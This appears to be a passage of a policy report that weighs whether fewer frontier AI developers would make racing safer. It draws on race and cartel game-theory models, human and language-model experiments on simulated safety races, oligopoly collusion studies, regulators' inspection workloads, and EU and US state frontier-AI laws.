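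But the clause takes effect only when every competitor has signed. This prevents developers from enjoying the extra safety without pledging anything, though it also gives each of them a veto. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance of signing, two developers would both sign 64 per cent of the time, while five would all sign only 33 per cent of the time. In the model, the developers are identical before the race, so either all of them want the clause or none does. Real companies differ in how they see the risks and the good causes, so a large field could fail to reach an agreement even if it badly needed one.

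Even a developer that already knows it is ahead can gain from signing a clause. Suppose enmity is 1, the leader's gap over the runner-up is 0.3 and d is 0.2. Without a clause, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which is also its expected payoff. If everyone pledges about 75 per cent of the prize, the leader can choose complete safety and its payoff rises to 0.85. Bova and colleagues found that a leader would often like to weaken a strong clause that it signed before it knew its position, but would still prefer that clause to none.

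### Two rivals as the worst number

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, found that danger appears as soon as a developer has one rival and that further rivals can make everyone more careful, which is nearly the opposite of the 2013 model's result.

In this model, each developer decides how loosely to restrict its own technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but if the loosest choice passes some unknown limit, everyone suffers a catastrophe. If there is no catastrophe, a developer's chance of winning depends on its strength compared with everyone else's, and a number α sets how much a small advantage counts. Each developer's payoff is −1 in a catastrophe, π if it wins and 0 if it loses safely.

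A developer that is stricter about safety than its laxest rival lowers its chance of winning without making anyone safer. All developers therefore end up equally lax, at a level that depends only on the one that values winning most. Removing any other developer affects the risk only by changing the number of rivals, so a licensing board would have to consider which companies it excludes as well as how many remain.

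With N developers, restraint can hold at a given level only if

α(N − 1)π/[N(N + π)]

is no greater than the percentage fall in everyone's chance of survival when that developer loosens its restrictions by 1 per cent. The expression measures the pressure to loosen. With α = 1 and π = 0.1, so that winning is worth a tenth of what a catastrophe costs, the pressure is zero for a single developer, 0.024 for two, 0.022 for three and 0.012 for seven. A licensing rule that cut the field from seven to three would raise it by almost 80 per cent.

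The pressure is greatest when the number of developers, N, is close to 1 + √(1 + π), where π is the size of the prize relative to the catastrophe. The worst number is therefore two if π is small and four if π is 8. A small π seems more plausible for a catastrophe that might kill everyone.

Polborn's results differ from those of the 2013 model mainly because the two make different assumptions about whose AI can cause the disaster. Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner's can, so a team in a large field has little reason to care about precautions it will probably never use. Polborn assumes that any developer's can, so each has a strong reason to be careful even if it is likely to lose. Extra strength is also less likely to change the result when there are many rivals. Polborn's assumption is closer to an industry in which several companies release powerful models at once. But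 a large field doesn't guarantee caution in Polborn's model. Complete recklessness by everyone is a possible equilibrium with any number of developers above one, because no developer gains by keeping its restrictions once all the others have dropped theirs.

Polborn is also one of the three economists behind the 2026 model, whose results favour fewer developers. The only drawback of restrictions in the 2025 model is lost strength, whereas safety in the 2026 model uses resources that a firm could put into speed. In a larger field, firms shift towards speed, which raises the chance in the 2026 model that AGI will be catastrophic when it arrives.

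Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size below which firms expect to benefit from reaching AGI. Above it, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. A firm that quit would give up its chance of the prize and still face much of the danger, because its rivals would continue. A promise by one company can't solve this problem, but the paper includes commitment devices among the policies that can help in some environments.

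The critical size matters for limits on computing power too. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI safer or more dangerous on arrival depends on which side of the critical size the industry is on. A regulator that didn't know which side that was couldn't tell whether capping each firm's resources would reduce the danger or only delay it.

In both the 2025 and 2026 models, a developer with no rivals is under no pressure to race. Their results differ for a cut from seven developers to three, which is much closer to what licensing would do. The effect of such a cut probably depends on whether safety mainly means spending more, as in the later model, or holding back a product that could beat a rival's.

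### Leads and luck

In the 2013 model, when everyone knows the ranking, a race becomes more dangerous as the leader's gap shrinks. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that the opposite can be true when states can wait to deploy a technology until they have learned how to reduce its risks.

If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is weak, the laggard holds back unless it catches up with the leader. A close race is then the more dangerous one, as in the 2013 model. But a laggard that is very hostile and not far behind will gamble on a technology it doesn't yet know how to use safely. If it catches up, it can afford to be more careful, and the shared risk falls. (Participants who fell behind in a laboratory race also chose unsafe development more often, according to *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*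 (2026).)

In the 2013 model, a leader that buys the runner-up can be more careful, because its nearest remaining rival is further behind. But if that rival is hostile and still has a chance, a longer lead could push it into taking risks, which weakens the case for mergers that lengthen a lead. Suppose American companies merged and their lead over Moonshot grew from three months to six. A Chinese government willing to accept second place might tolerate the gap, while one that saw American success as a disaster might tell Moonshot to skip its tests. The number of American companies alone therefore wouldn't determine how much risk Moonshot took.

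Better safety methods can backfire in a similar way. When states are holding back their riskiest technologies, making those technologies somewhat safer can lead the states to deploy them, which cancels some or all of the benefit. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation.

Luck matters as well as the size of a lead. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a state with performance level x beats one with performance level y with probability

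e^(mx)/(e^(mx) + e^(my))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52 per cent of the time at m = 1, 65 per cent at m = 6 and 99 per cent at m = 50. The 2013 model is the case in which m is infinite.

In an example with an enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, public knowledge of capabilities was more dangerous than private knowledge when m was above about 6 and safer when it was below. Luck most affects rivals who know they are close. They gain most from cutting corners when any small advantage wins, so they become much more careful when a small advantage is no longer enough. States that know only their own strength respond more slowly.

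Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb to show how a race can become more decisive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much a given effort would help. American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk enough for the United States to forecast how long the work would take. It went ahead with the first test in 1945, although some of its physicists still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere.

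It is hard to say where AI lies on this scale. Companies can predict fairly well that more computing power will improve their models, which points to a decisive race, but trailing companies caught up quickly in the summer of 2026, which suggests that a lead guarantees little. If so, publishing how capable each company's models are would be safer than the 2013 model implies, and government inspectors would have less reason to keep their findings secret.

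### Mistakes without a race

Even developers that don't care who wins could cause a disaster by misjudging a risk. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Suppose several people share good aims, and any of them can take an action that would affect everyone. Each estimates, imperfectly, whether the action would do more good than harm, and takes it if the good seems greater. The action then happens whenever the most optimistic person favours it, even if everyone else correctly thinks it is harmful.

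If each developer has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly going ahead with a dangerous model, the chance that at least one of n developers does so is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is 5 per cent for one developer, 14 per cent for three, 30 per cent for seven and 40 per cent for ten. In the 2013 model, most of the benefit comes from removing the last few rivals, but here each removal helps by a similar amount. Going from ten developers to nine lowers the risk by about three percentage points, and going from three to two lowers it by between four and five. Cutting the number from seven to three would therefore be worthwhile even if it did not slow the race.

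The calculation assumes that developers make mistakes independently, but they hire from the same pool of researchers, train similar models and often rely on similar tests. If one company misses a flaw, the others may well miss it too. Suppose that half the time they all rely on the same judgement, which is wrong 5 per cent of the time, and that otherwise each judges independently with the same error rate. The chance that at least one goes ahead then falls from 14 to 10 per cent for three developers, and from 40 to 23 per cent for ten. If they always made the same mistakes, the chance would be 5 per cent for any number of developers, so closing some of them would not reduce it.

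In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) found that a race to deploy too early becomes more likely as companies' technologies become more alike. They also describe the reverse problem, in which companies hold back to learn from a rival's experiments. An industry of near-identical companies might therefore have fewer independent chances to make a mistake but be more tempted to deploy too early.

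Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose that each person give weight to what the others think before acting. One way to do this is to vote. If three developers agreed to release a type of model only when at least two thought it safe, the chance of a wrong release would fall from 14 per cent to 0.7 per cent. With five developers and a majority of three, it would be about 0.1 per cent. Both figures are well below the 5 per cent for a single developer, which has nobody to overrule it. This supports Konwinski's argument that more independent people find more errors, provided that no company can ignore the result of the vote. Shared mistakes weaken this approach too. If the three developers relied on the same judgement half the time, a vote would reduce the risk only to about 3 per cent.

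Another version of the argument compares building AI systems to drawing balls from an urn. Some balls are safe systems and others are dangerous, and nobody can be sure which kind they will draw. Fewer developers would mean fewer draws. A single cautious developer could also examine each ball before drawing again, and use the safe systems to help make the next ones safer.

This version counts systems, so the number of companies is only a rough guide to the number of draws. One company that trains twelve new models makes as many draws as three companies that train four each. A licensing rule that cut the number of companies without limiting what the remaining ones build might barely change the number of draws.

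The urn argument also depends on one dangerous system doing more harm than safe systems can prevent. People who think so point out that a pandemic is easier to start than to stop, and that humans are easy to kill or threaten. Their critics reply that a company that learned to build safe AI could share its methods, prove to governments that safety was affordable, or use its systems to defend against dangerous ones. Suppose each developer independently has an 80 per cent chance of building a safe system. With three developers, there is a 51 per cent chance that all succeed and a 99 per cent chance that at least one does. A single developer is therefore the better choice if one failure ruins everything, and three are better if one success is enough. The critics' view seems more persuasive while AI systems are still weak enough for people to contain a failure, but it becomes harder to defend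 if a single failure could be irreversible.

### Keeping an agreement

A vote on releases, like any pact to slow down, works only if the developers abide by it. Economists studying cartels developed a standard way to calculate when rivals will keep a deal that no court enforces.

Suppose n companies sell the same product and agree to charge a high price. Together they earn a profit of 1 in each period, so each earns 1/n. A company that secretly undercuts the others takes the whole profit for one period. The others then cut their prices too, and nobody makes a profit again. Let δ (delta) be the companies' patience, meaning what a gain in the next period is worth today compared with the same gain now. A company that keeps the deal gets

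1/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = 1/[n(1 − δ)]

A company that cheats gets 1. Keeping the deal is at least as good if 1/[n(1 − δ)] is 1 or more, which gives

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

To sustain a cartel, two companies need a patience of at least 0.5, three need 0.67, five need 0.8 and ten need 0.9. Cheating brings the same gain whatever the cartel's size, but each extra member leaves everyone with a smaller share to lose. The same logic would make an agreement on restraint more stable among fewer frontier developers, if going slowly together were worth something to all of them.

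The length of a period, meaning the time the others need to notice cheating and respond, matters at least as much as the number of members. If companies value next year's gains at 80 per cent of this year's and can respond only once a year, an agreement among five is barely stable. If they can respond within a month, they value next month's gains at about 98 per cent of this month's, and the same condition for stability allows up to 54 members. With quick and reliable detection, having ten developers rather than three would hardly affect whether they kept the agreement.

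The condition shows only that an agreement can last, since everyone cheating is also an equilibrium. The formula doesn't account for negotiating terms that everyone accepts, which is likely to be harder in a larger group.

AI fits the textbook case badly if a cheat can win the race for good, since the threat of a price war means nothing to a company that no longer has competitors. Suppose that a developer that breaks the agreement takes everything in the current period and then has a probability w of keeping everything for ever. Otherwise, the agreement collapses as before. The condition becomes

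δ ≥ (1 − 1/n)/(1 − w)

No amount of patience can sustain an agreement among n developers once w, a cheat's chance of permanent victory, reaches 1/n. Two developers can keep an agreement only if that chance is below 50 per cent, and five only if it is below 20 per cent. Smaller groups can therefore keep agreements when cheating is more likely to bring permanent victory, but even two developers can't rely on the threat of retaliation if the first to reach some level of AI is certain to win for good.

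Hidden cheating causes a similar problem. If a cheat collects the full gain in every period until the others catch it, and they have a probability q of doing so each time, the condition is

δ ≥ (n − 1)/(n − 1 + q)

The table gives the minimum patience for the standard case and for each of these problems on its own.

| Developers | Cheating always seen, no permanent winner | Others catch a cheat 20% of the time | Cheat has a 15% chance of winning for good |
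|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.98 | Impossible |

Two developers that catch cheating only a fifth of the time need more patience to keep a pact than five that always catch it. If they never catch it, no level of patience below 1 is enough. A government that wanted the pact to last might therefore gain more from improving detection than from reducing the number of leading developers from five to two.

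Han and colleagues found the same weakness in short races. Some of their developers start out safe but stop taking precautions as soon as a rival does. This threat of retaliation doesn't make safe behaviour any easier to sustain in a short race, because the unsafe developer wins before retaliation can do it much harm. But in a long race between two developers, with the same values of b, c and s as before and no regulator, developers that are always safe can compete with unsafe ones only if the risk of disaster is above 64 per cent. For those that retaliate, the threshold is only 25 per cent.

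Their formula for a long race gives that 25 per cent threshold for any number of developers, but it assumes that a disaster harms only the developers that were unsafe from the start. If a disaster takes everyone's gains, small groups keep their advantage, because the threshold rises to 50 per cent for two developers and 75 per cent for three, and four or more can't sustain safe behaviour in this way at all.

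Besides the threat of retaliation, the prospect of losing a deal's benefits can hold it together. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact that works this way, in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being ahead are high, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals is in a middle range. A licensing rule that helped or held back one rival could move the gap out of that range, even if the number of developers stayed the same.

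## Experiments with people and AI models in simulated races

The formulas for races and agreements assume that players work out what is best for them and do it. Real people misjudge odds and copy one another, so it helps to see what they choose when money depends on it. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han turned the model from the 2019 study of many-round races, which Han worked on, into a game for volunteers. They report the results in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*.

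### A race between two people

Each volunteer represented a company racing one rival for technological supremacy. In every round, both companies chose at the same time between safe development, which moved a company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. Each company earned 1 point for the round if both were safe and 2 if both were unsafe. If only one was unsafe, it earned 2.4 and the safe company earned 0.6.

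The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one, so nobody knew which round would be the last. The company that had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize. Unsafe development also increased a company's risk of a setback. This risk was the share of rounds in which the company had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, which was fixed for each pair. Only a company that won or tied could have a setback, and it then lost everything it had earned in the race.

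Domingos and Han preregistered their main predictions, recording them before collecting data so that they could not choose them to fit the results. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60. They also expected people's appetite for risk, measured by a choice of gambles in a separate task, to affect how safely they played. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, volunteers chose unsafe development 56 per cent of the time at both risk levels, and their appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The researchers added the 10 per cent level after seeing how the first volunteers behaved, and the unsafe share at that level was 64 per cent.

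The prize rules may explain why such different risks had so little effect. The table shows the points a company could expect in a race of nine rounds, the average length.

| Maximum risk | Both companies always safe | Both always unsafe | Unsafe once, against a rival that is always safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

Two companies that are always unsafe do very badly at the highest risk level. But a company that is unsafe in only one round finishes half a step ahead of a safe rival and takes the whole prize, with only a 10 per cent risk of losing everything even at the highest level. This strategy does almost as well at a risk level of 90 per cent as at 10 per cent. The rival can respond with an unsafe move of its own, which gives each company a reason to make another.

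The model that Domingos and Han used to interpret their results does not include that trick. Its players always play safe, always play unsafe, or start with one of the two and then copy the opponent's last move. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the model and found that, at its standard settings, unsafe play falls from 98 per cent to 2 per cent as the maximum risk rises from 60 to 90. The volunteers showed no such drop, and a version of the model with more random behaviour fits them better.

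### Copying a rival and falling behind

The experiment's better-known findings are exploratory, meaning Domingos and Han looked for them after their predictions had failed. They analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

The clearest pattern was that volunteers imitated their opponents. When a volunteer had just played safe and the race was about level, the odds that their next move would be unsafe were roughly 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just made an unsafe move. Volunteers who started with an unsafe move were also somewhat more likely to make others later.

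The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both companies had just played safe, each step that a volunteer was behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third. That result is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out the volunteer's first move. Among volunteers who had just made an unsafe move, the estimates suggest that those in front were slightly more likely to make another. The effect of position is hard to isolate, partly because unsafe moves are faster, so habitually reckless players tend to be ahead. Winners were unsafe more often than losers, by 16 percentage points.

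A regression that Domingos and Han planned in advance also gives weaker support. It accounts for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout the race. With that adjustment, the estimated effects of the opponent's last move and the volunteer's position are still in the expected direction, but neither quite reaches statistical significance on its own.

If people do imitate their rivals, that is one reason to worry about a larger field. Suppose each rival is unsafe in 56 per cent of rounds, independently of the others. A company with one rival then sees an unsafe move in 56 per cent of rounds, while a company with two sees at least one in 81 per cent, and a company with four in 96 per cent. If one unsafe rival is enough to make a company unsafe too, caution would quickly collapse in a large field. But people might respond to what most of their rivals do, in which case extra rivals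 would change little.

The experiment can't settle whether having fewer developers would help, because every race had exactly two players. Nobody raced against two rivals or developed a technology alone, so it doesn't even show that having a rival makes people act less safely. A setback also hurt only the volunteer who had it, whereas the argument for having fewer frontier developers is mostly about disasters that would hurt everyone.

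### AI models in larger races

Pham and colleagues, including Domingos and Han, extended the game to up to five players and replaced the volunteers with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, each raced against copies of itself in groups of three, four and five. The models made 6,120 decisions in 180 races. The table shows how often they chose unsafe development.

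| Model | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of players for either model. GPT-5-nano played less safely with four players than with three, and a little more safely with five than with four, while GPT-5.4-nano played recklessly in groups of every size. Each figure comes from only 30 races, and the decisions within a race influence one another, so the 6,120 decisions are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent decisions would be.

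In a separate set of two-player races, GPT-5-nano was unsafe about 14 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4-nano about 55 per cent. GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe far more often against two rivals than against one, but Pham and colleagues did not match the two sets of races, so another difference in the set-up could have caused the increase.

Even the races with three to five players don't isolate the effect of group size. The payoffs follow the formula in the 2019 model, so playing safe earns fewer points in a larger group. When every company plays safe, each one earns 0.33 points a round in a group of three, earns nothing in a group of four, and loses points in a group of five. The larger groups also needed longer instructions, and language models can react to wording that shouldn't matter.

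In some races, the instructions described the head of the company as cautious or as keen on risk. GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe in about 3 per cent of its decisions with the two most cautious descriptions, and in 99 per cent with the two boldest. Group size changed its rate of unsafe decisions by about three percentage points. A sentence in a prompt is a direct hint about how to play, so this is weak evidence that the character of a company's boss matters more than the number of its rivals. But the comparison shows how easily a small change in the set-up could outweigh any effect of the number of rivals.

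GPT-5-nano did seem to respond to its position when the instructions said nothing about the boss. It was unsafe in 20 per cent of decisions when leading and 33 per cent when last. With bolder instructions, the leaders were unsafe more often than the other players. Pham and colleagues suspect that being ahead did little to cause this, because a company that has often been unsafe is more likely to be in the lead.

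It is also unclear whether such models can follow the game, and a model that doesn't know the state of the race can't be reacting to it, even if its moves look sensible. Pham and colleagues tested another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on its understanding of the two-player race. It answered 97 per cent of questions about the rules correctly and could always look up the payoff for a single round. But it was right only 22 per cent of the time when it had to work out how a round of moves would change the state of the race, and only 17 per cent of the time on expected payoffs.

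Qwen's poor results mean that nobody should assume GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, the two models in the larger races, understood what they were doing. The results don't prove that those two were confused, because Qwen wasn't in the larger races. The human volunteers had to pass a comprehension test before racing, and 27 of the 471 who signed up had to leave after failing it five times.

The models also cannot simply stand in for people. In two-player races, GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe almost exactly as often as the volunteers. But the opponent's last move was by far the best predictor of what a person would do next, and almost useless for predicting GPT-5.4-nano. More capable models might follow the race without trouble, but researchers would still need to compare them with people before inferring much from their choices about how company leaders behave.

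### Markets with two, three and four sellers

Since the 1960s, economists have run laboratory experiments that vary the number of rivals, though the subjects play competing sellers rather than AI companies. The sellers all gain by keeping prices high or output low, but each is tempted to lower its price or produce more. When they hold back without discussing it, economists call this tacit collusion. It is bad for customers, but it takes the same kind of self-control as an unspoken agreement to develop AI slowly.

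*Two are few and four are many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2004) reports the best-known experiment of this type. Groups of two to five sellers chose how much to produce in each of 25 rounds. *Tacit Collusion in Oligopolies and Regulated Industries* (Horstmann, 2016) later put the results of this and other experiments on a common scale, where 0 per cent means the price was no higher than in the single-round Nash equilibrium and 100 per cent means it was as high as a monopoly would charge.

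Horstmann also ran a new experiment with 212 students, who faced the same rivals for 60 rounds and could see everyone's prices, output and profits. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, tested groups of up to eight in another experiment on the scale. The table gives the scores for sellers who could not talk to one another.

| Experiment | Sellers chose | 2 sellers | 3 sellers | 4 sellers | Larger groups |
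|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huck and colleagues | Output | 40% | 3% | 7% | −11% (5 sellers) |
| Fonseca and Normann | Price | 50% | – | 6% | 3% (6 sellers), 1% (8 sellers) |
| Horstmann | Price | 83% | 61% | 43% | – |
| Horstmann | Output | 63% | 40% | 28% | – |

Pairs held back much more than larger groups in every experiment. However, the level of cooperation varied a lot between experiments, and four sellers in Horstmann's experiment colluded about as much as two in Huck's, so there is no fixed group size at which cooperation breaks down.

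Researchers disagree about whether three sellers collude more than four. Horstmann's groups of three scored higher than the groups of four, but the gap could have been due to chance, and a comparison of earlier experiments also showed no clear difference. But *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies* (Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr, 2018), which combines a review of past studies with two experiments involving 368 participants, found that collusion falls at each step from two sellers to three to four, including when some sellers are stronger than others.

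In Fonseca and Normann's experiment, cutting the group from eight sellers to four raised the score by only five points, while cutting it from four to two raised it by 44. In the 2013 race model, too, most of the benefit comes from removing the last few rivals. A licensing rule that left three frontier developers would leave one more than the two at which silent cooperation works best.

More practice doesn't necessarily help larger groups collude. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth let sellers play for 1,200 rounds, far longer than in most experiments. Pairs gradually learned to collude, but no group of four did so permanently. On average, the groups of four kept producing more than the Nash equilibrium predicts, which means they competed even harder than purely self-interested sellers would.

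### Numbers or incentives

An extra seller both adds one more person to trust and reduces what each seller gains from cooperation compared with cheating. In Horstmann's price experiment with two sellers, the extra profit that a seller earned in each round of full cooperation was 75 per cent of what it could gain by cheating once. That figure was 56 per cent with three sellers and 44 per cent with four. In the formula for cartels, an extra seller also reduces the gain from cooperation compared with cheating.

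*Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* describes an experiment that changed the number of sellers but kept the incentives to collude the same. Group size had no direct effect on average output or profit. The paper concludes that the differences in earlier experiments were caused by changes in incentives, or in how easily players notice the cooperative choice.

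If that is right, the number of developers is a rough measure of how much each has to gain by cheating. A merger that left two companies competing for a much larger prize might make restraint harder. Many developers could still show restraint if something such as quick penalties or the windfall clause made cheating less attractive.

Trust may still matter in other settings. Martinez-Martinez and Normann point out in their work on the prisoner's dilemma that an extra player can make people less willing to cooperate, even where cooperation remains an equilibrium, because cooperating becomes riskier. If one defector is enough to ruin the arrangement and a player is 90 per cent sure that each other player will cooperate, the player would put the chance of success at 90 per cent with one partner but only 53 per cent with six.

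### What happens when rivals can talk

Company leaders can meet, explain themselves and make promises, so experiments that allow communication resemble an attempt at a joint slowdown more closely than experiments that don't.

*Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence* (Fonseca, Li and Normann, 2018) compared groups of two, four and six sellers, with and without written messages. Nothing forced sellers to keep their word. Smaller groups colluded more when sellers could not exchange messages, but the number of sellers made no significant difference when they could. Fonseca and Normann had earlier found that talking raised profits in groups of every size, although the gain did not grow steadily with the number of sellers.

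This result counts against the claim that restraint needs a very small field. If six rivals who can talk do about as well as two, cutting today's seven or so frontier developers to three would matter much less than getting them to negotiate. But an experiment this small could have missed a modest effect, and its sellers only had to agree on how much to produce, whereas developers would have to agree on which work to stop, how to measure it and when to start again.

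Evidence from real cartels matches the experiments that allowed communication better than those that didn't. Davies and Olczak (2008) found that cartels in a sample of prosecuted cases had six members on average, often of considerably different sizes. Fonseca and colleagues argue that such cases overstate how common large cartels are if two sellers can raise prices without the meetings and messages that get companies prosecuted. Court records therefore can't show how much harder collusion gets as a group grows, though they do show that groups of six can collude.

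In *Institutional Authority and Collusion*, Sonntag and Zizzo (2014) found another way to get larger groups to hold back. In their experiment, firms left production decisions to middle managers and nudged them informally. Managers who deferred to authority colluded more, and this happened with four firms as well as two. The people at an AI company who decide when to start a training run or release a model might likewise respond to quiet encouragement from its leaders, even without a formal agreement between rivals.

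### From holding back output to holding back AI

The experiments on output most resemble restraint on AI, because sellers cooperate by producing less than they would like. For several reasons, though, they are likely to overstate how well a small group of AI developers would cooperate.

A seller who cheats in one of these games earns more for about a round before the others respond, whereas a developer that cheats might win the race for good. Horstmann's students also saw exactly what every rival had done, while a developer can hide an unreleased model. Holding back earned the students higher profits every round. A developer that delays a model for more testing loses income now to avoid a disaster that may never happen, and it can't easily tell whether the delay made any difference.

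The effect of response speed is harder to judge. In theory, an agreement should be easier to sustain when rivals can react quickly. Horstmann tested this with 240 students in groups of two and three. Some made their choices in separate rounds that lasted about 30 seconds on average, while others could change their price or output at any moment. Contrary to Horstmann's expectation, the students who could react at once colluded less. In an earlier experiment by Friedman and Oprea, however, faster reactions increased cooperation. Pairs playing a one-minute prisoner's dilemma cooperated about 90 per cent of the time if they could switch at any moment, and hardly ever if they had to make one choice for the whole minute. Quick detection is probably still better than slow detection for developers, but these results suggest that faster reactions may not always lead to more restraint.

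None of these experiments both puts people in a race over safety and varies the number of developers. A study that did could build on the game by Domingos and Han, comparing people who develop alone with groups of two, three, five and seven. It would need to keep the gain from an unsafe move the same in every group, as the *Market Concentration* experiment did for collusion, to separate the effect of the number of developers from the effect of incentives. It should also let members talk to each other in some groups but not in others.

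Experiments with larger groups would need many more participants, because the strength of the evidence depends on the number of separate groups. The 340 people who completed the two-player experiment would make 170 pairs, but only 68 groups of five or 48 groups of seven.

Such an experiment could also test why the race models disagree. In one version, only the winner's unsafe work could cause a disaster for everyone, as Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman assumed. In another, any player's unsafe work could, as Polborn assumed. If people respond as the models predict, adding rivals should make players more reckless in the first version and could make them more careful in the second.

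## What inspectors and treaty verifiers would have to check

Having fewer developers saves inspectors work only on tasks they must repeat for each developer. Inspectors also have to test models, visit data centres and trace chips, and a merger between two companies may leave them with just as many of each to check.

### Five companies or twenty

Suppose a regulator oversees five frontier developers that use 40 data centres between them, and each developer trains three models a year that need testing. Then suppose there are twenty developers instead, with the same 40 data centres and still three models each. The table uses invented workloads, in weeks of one inspector's time per year.

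| Task | Time needed | 5 companies | 20 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing safety procedures | 40 per company | 200 | 800 |
| Interviewing staff | 10 per company | 50 | 200 |
| Evaluating models | 8 per model | 120 | 480 |
| Inspecting data centres | 10 per data centre | 400 | 400 |
| Tracking chips | 200 for a national register | 200 | 200 |
| Total | | 970 | 2,080 |

Quadrupling the number of companies roughly doubles the work. If each inspector works 40 weeks a year, the regulator needs about 24 inspectors for five companies and 52 for twenty. Paying the extra 28 inspectors $500,000 each would cost $14 million a year, which is tiny compared with the cost of training frontier models. Finding 28 more people with the right skills would be harder.

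The time saved depends on what else falls with the number of companies. If the twenty companies trained only 15 models in total, as the five do, their total would fall to 1,720 weeks. Interviews might not take much less time after a merger, since the merged company would have more staff. Having fewer companies would most clearly save time on audits, because each company has its own safety procedures.

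### How many developers current laws cover

The main laws on frontier AI place duties on developers that cross a threshold, but none requires a licence to cross it.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), basic arithmetic steps in a computer. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

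California, New York and Illinois set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. Illinois counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The heavier duties apply only to "large" developers, which also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting their affiliates. New York originally used computation to decide which developers were large. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that an amendment replaced this with California's revenue test. The amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

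These laws give inspectors different amounts to check. New York's law, as published by the State Senate, requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services oversees the law. Illinois also requires audits, but that duty and the framework requirement start a year after its disclosure and whistleblower rules, which take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

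Probably fewer than ten developers now face the heavier state duties. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* puts the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP at only a handful, so they come from at most a handful of developers. The EU's lower threshold covers more developers. Crowell & Moring also note that the state laws apply to developers based elsewhere if people in those states can use their models. In principle that could include Moonshot or Zhipu, though a state might struggle to collect a fine from a company in Beijing.

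The revenue test leaves a safety gap because a start-up with billions of dollars from investors and nothing yet to sell could train a frontier model and escape the heavier duties. The three-state arrangement also creates extra work, regardless of the number of developers. The laws are similar enough for a company to prepare one framework for all three, but three sets of officials may then check it unless the states agree to share the work.

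### Why fixed thresholds cover more models each year

A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP covers a small field only while that much computation is rare. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 45 to 148 models will have crossed this threshold by the end of 2028, and that 103 to 306 will have crossed the EU's. These are 90 per cent ranges, and the middle estimates are probably too low because the forecast relies on a database that omits some models. Crowell & Moring cite similar projections of about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP in 2027 and more than 200 in 2030.

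The number rises faster every year because the threshold is fixed while computing power grows. New AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). If a company needs all its chips for 100 days to reach the threshold, and its capacity grows at that rate, it will need 40 days the next year and 16 the year after. More companies can therefore reach the threshold, and those that already could can now do so several times a year.

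Under a licensing rule with a fixed threshold, a growing number of developers would therefore apply, and the regulator would have to either approve them and let the field grow or refuse many of them to keep it small.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* also considers a moving threshold, which would cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. That would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year up to 2028, which an agency could plan for. But a model that could help someone make a biological weapon in 2027 could still do so in 2029, when models twenty times larger exist and the rule no longer covers it.

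### Regulating companies instead of models

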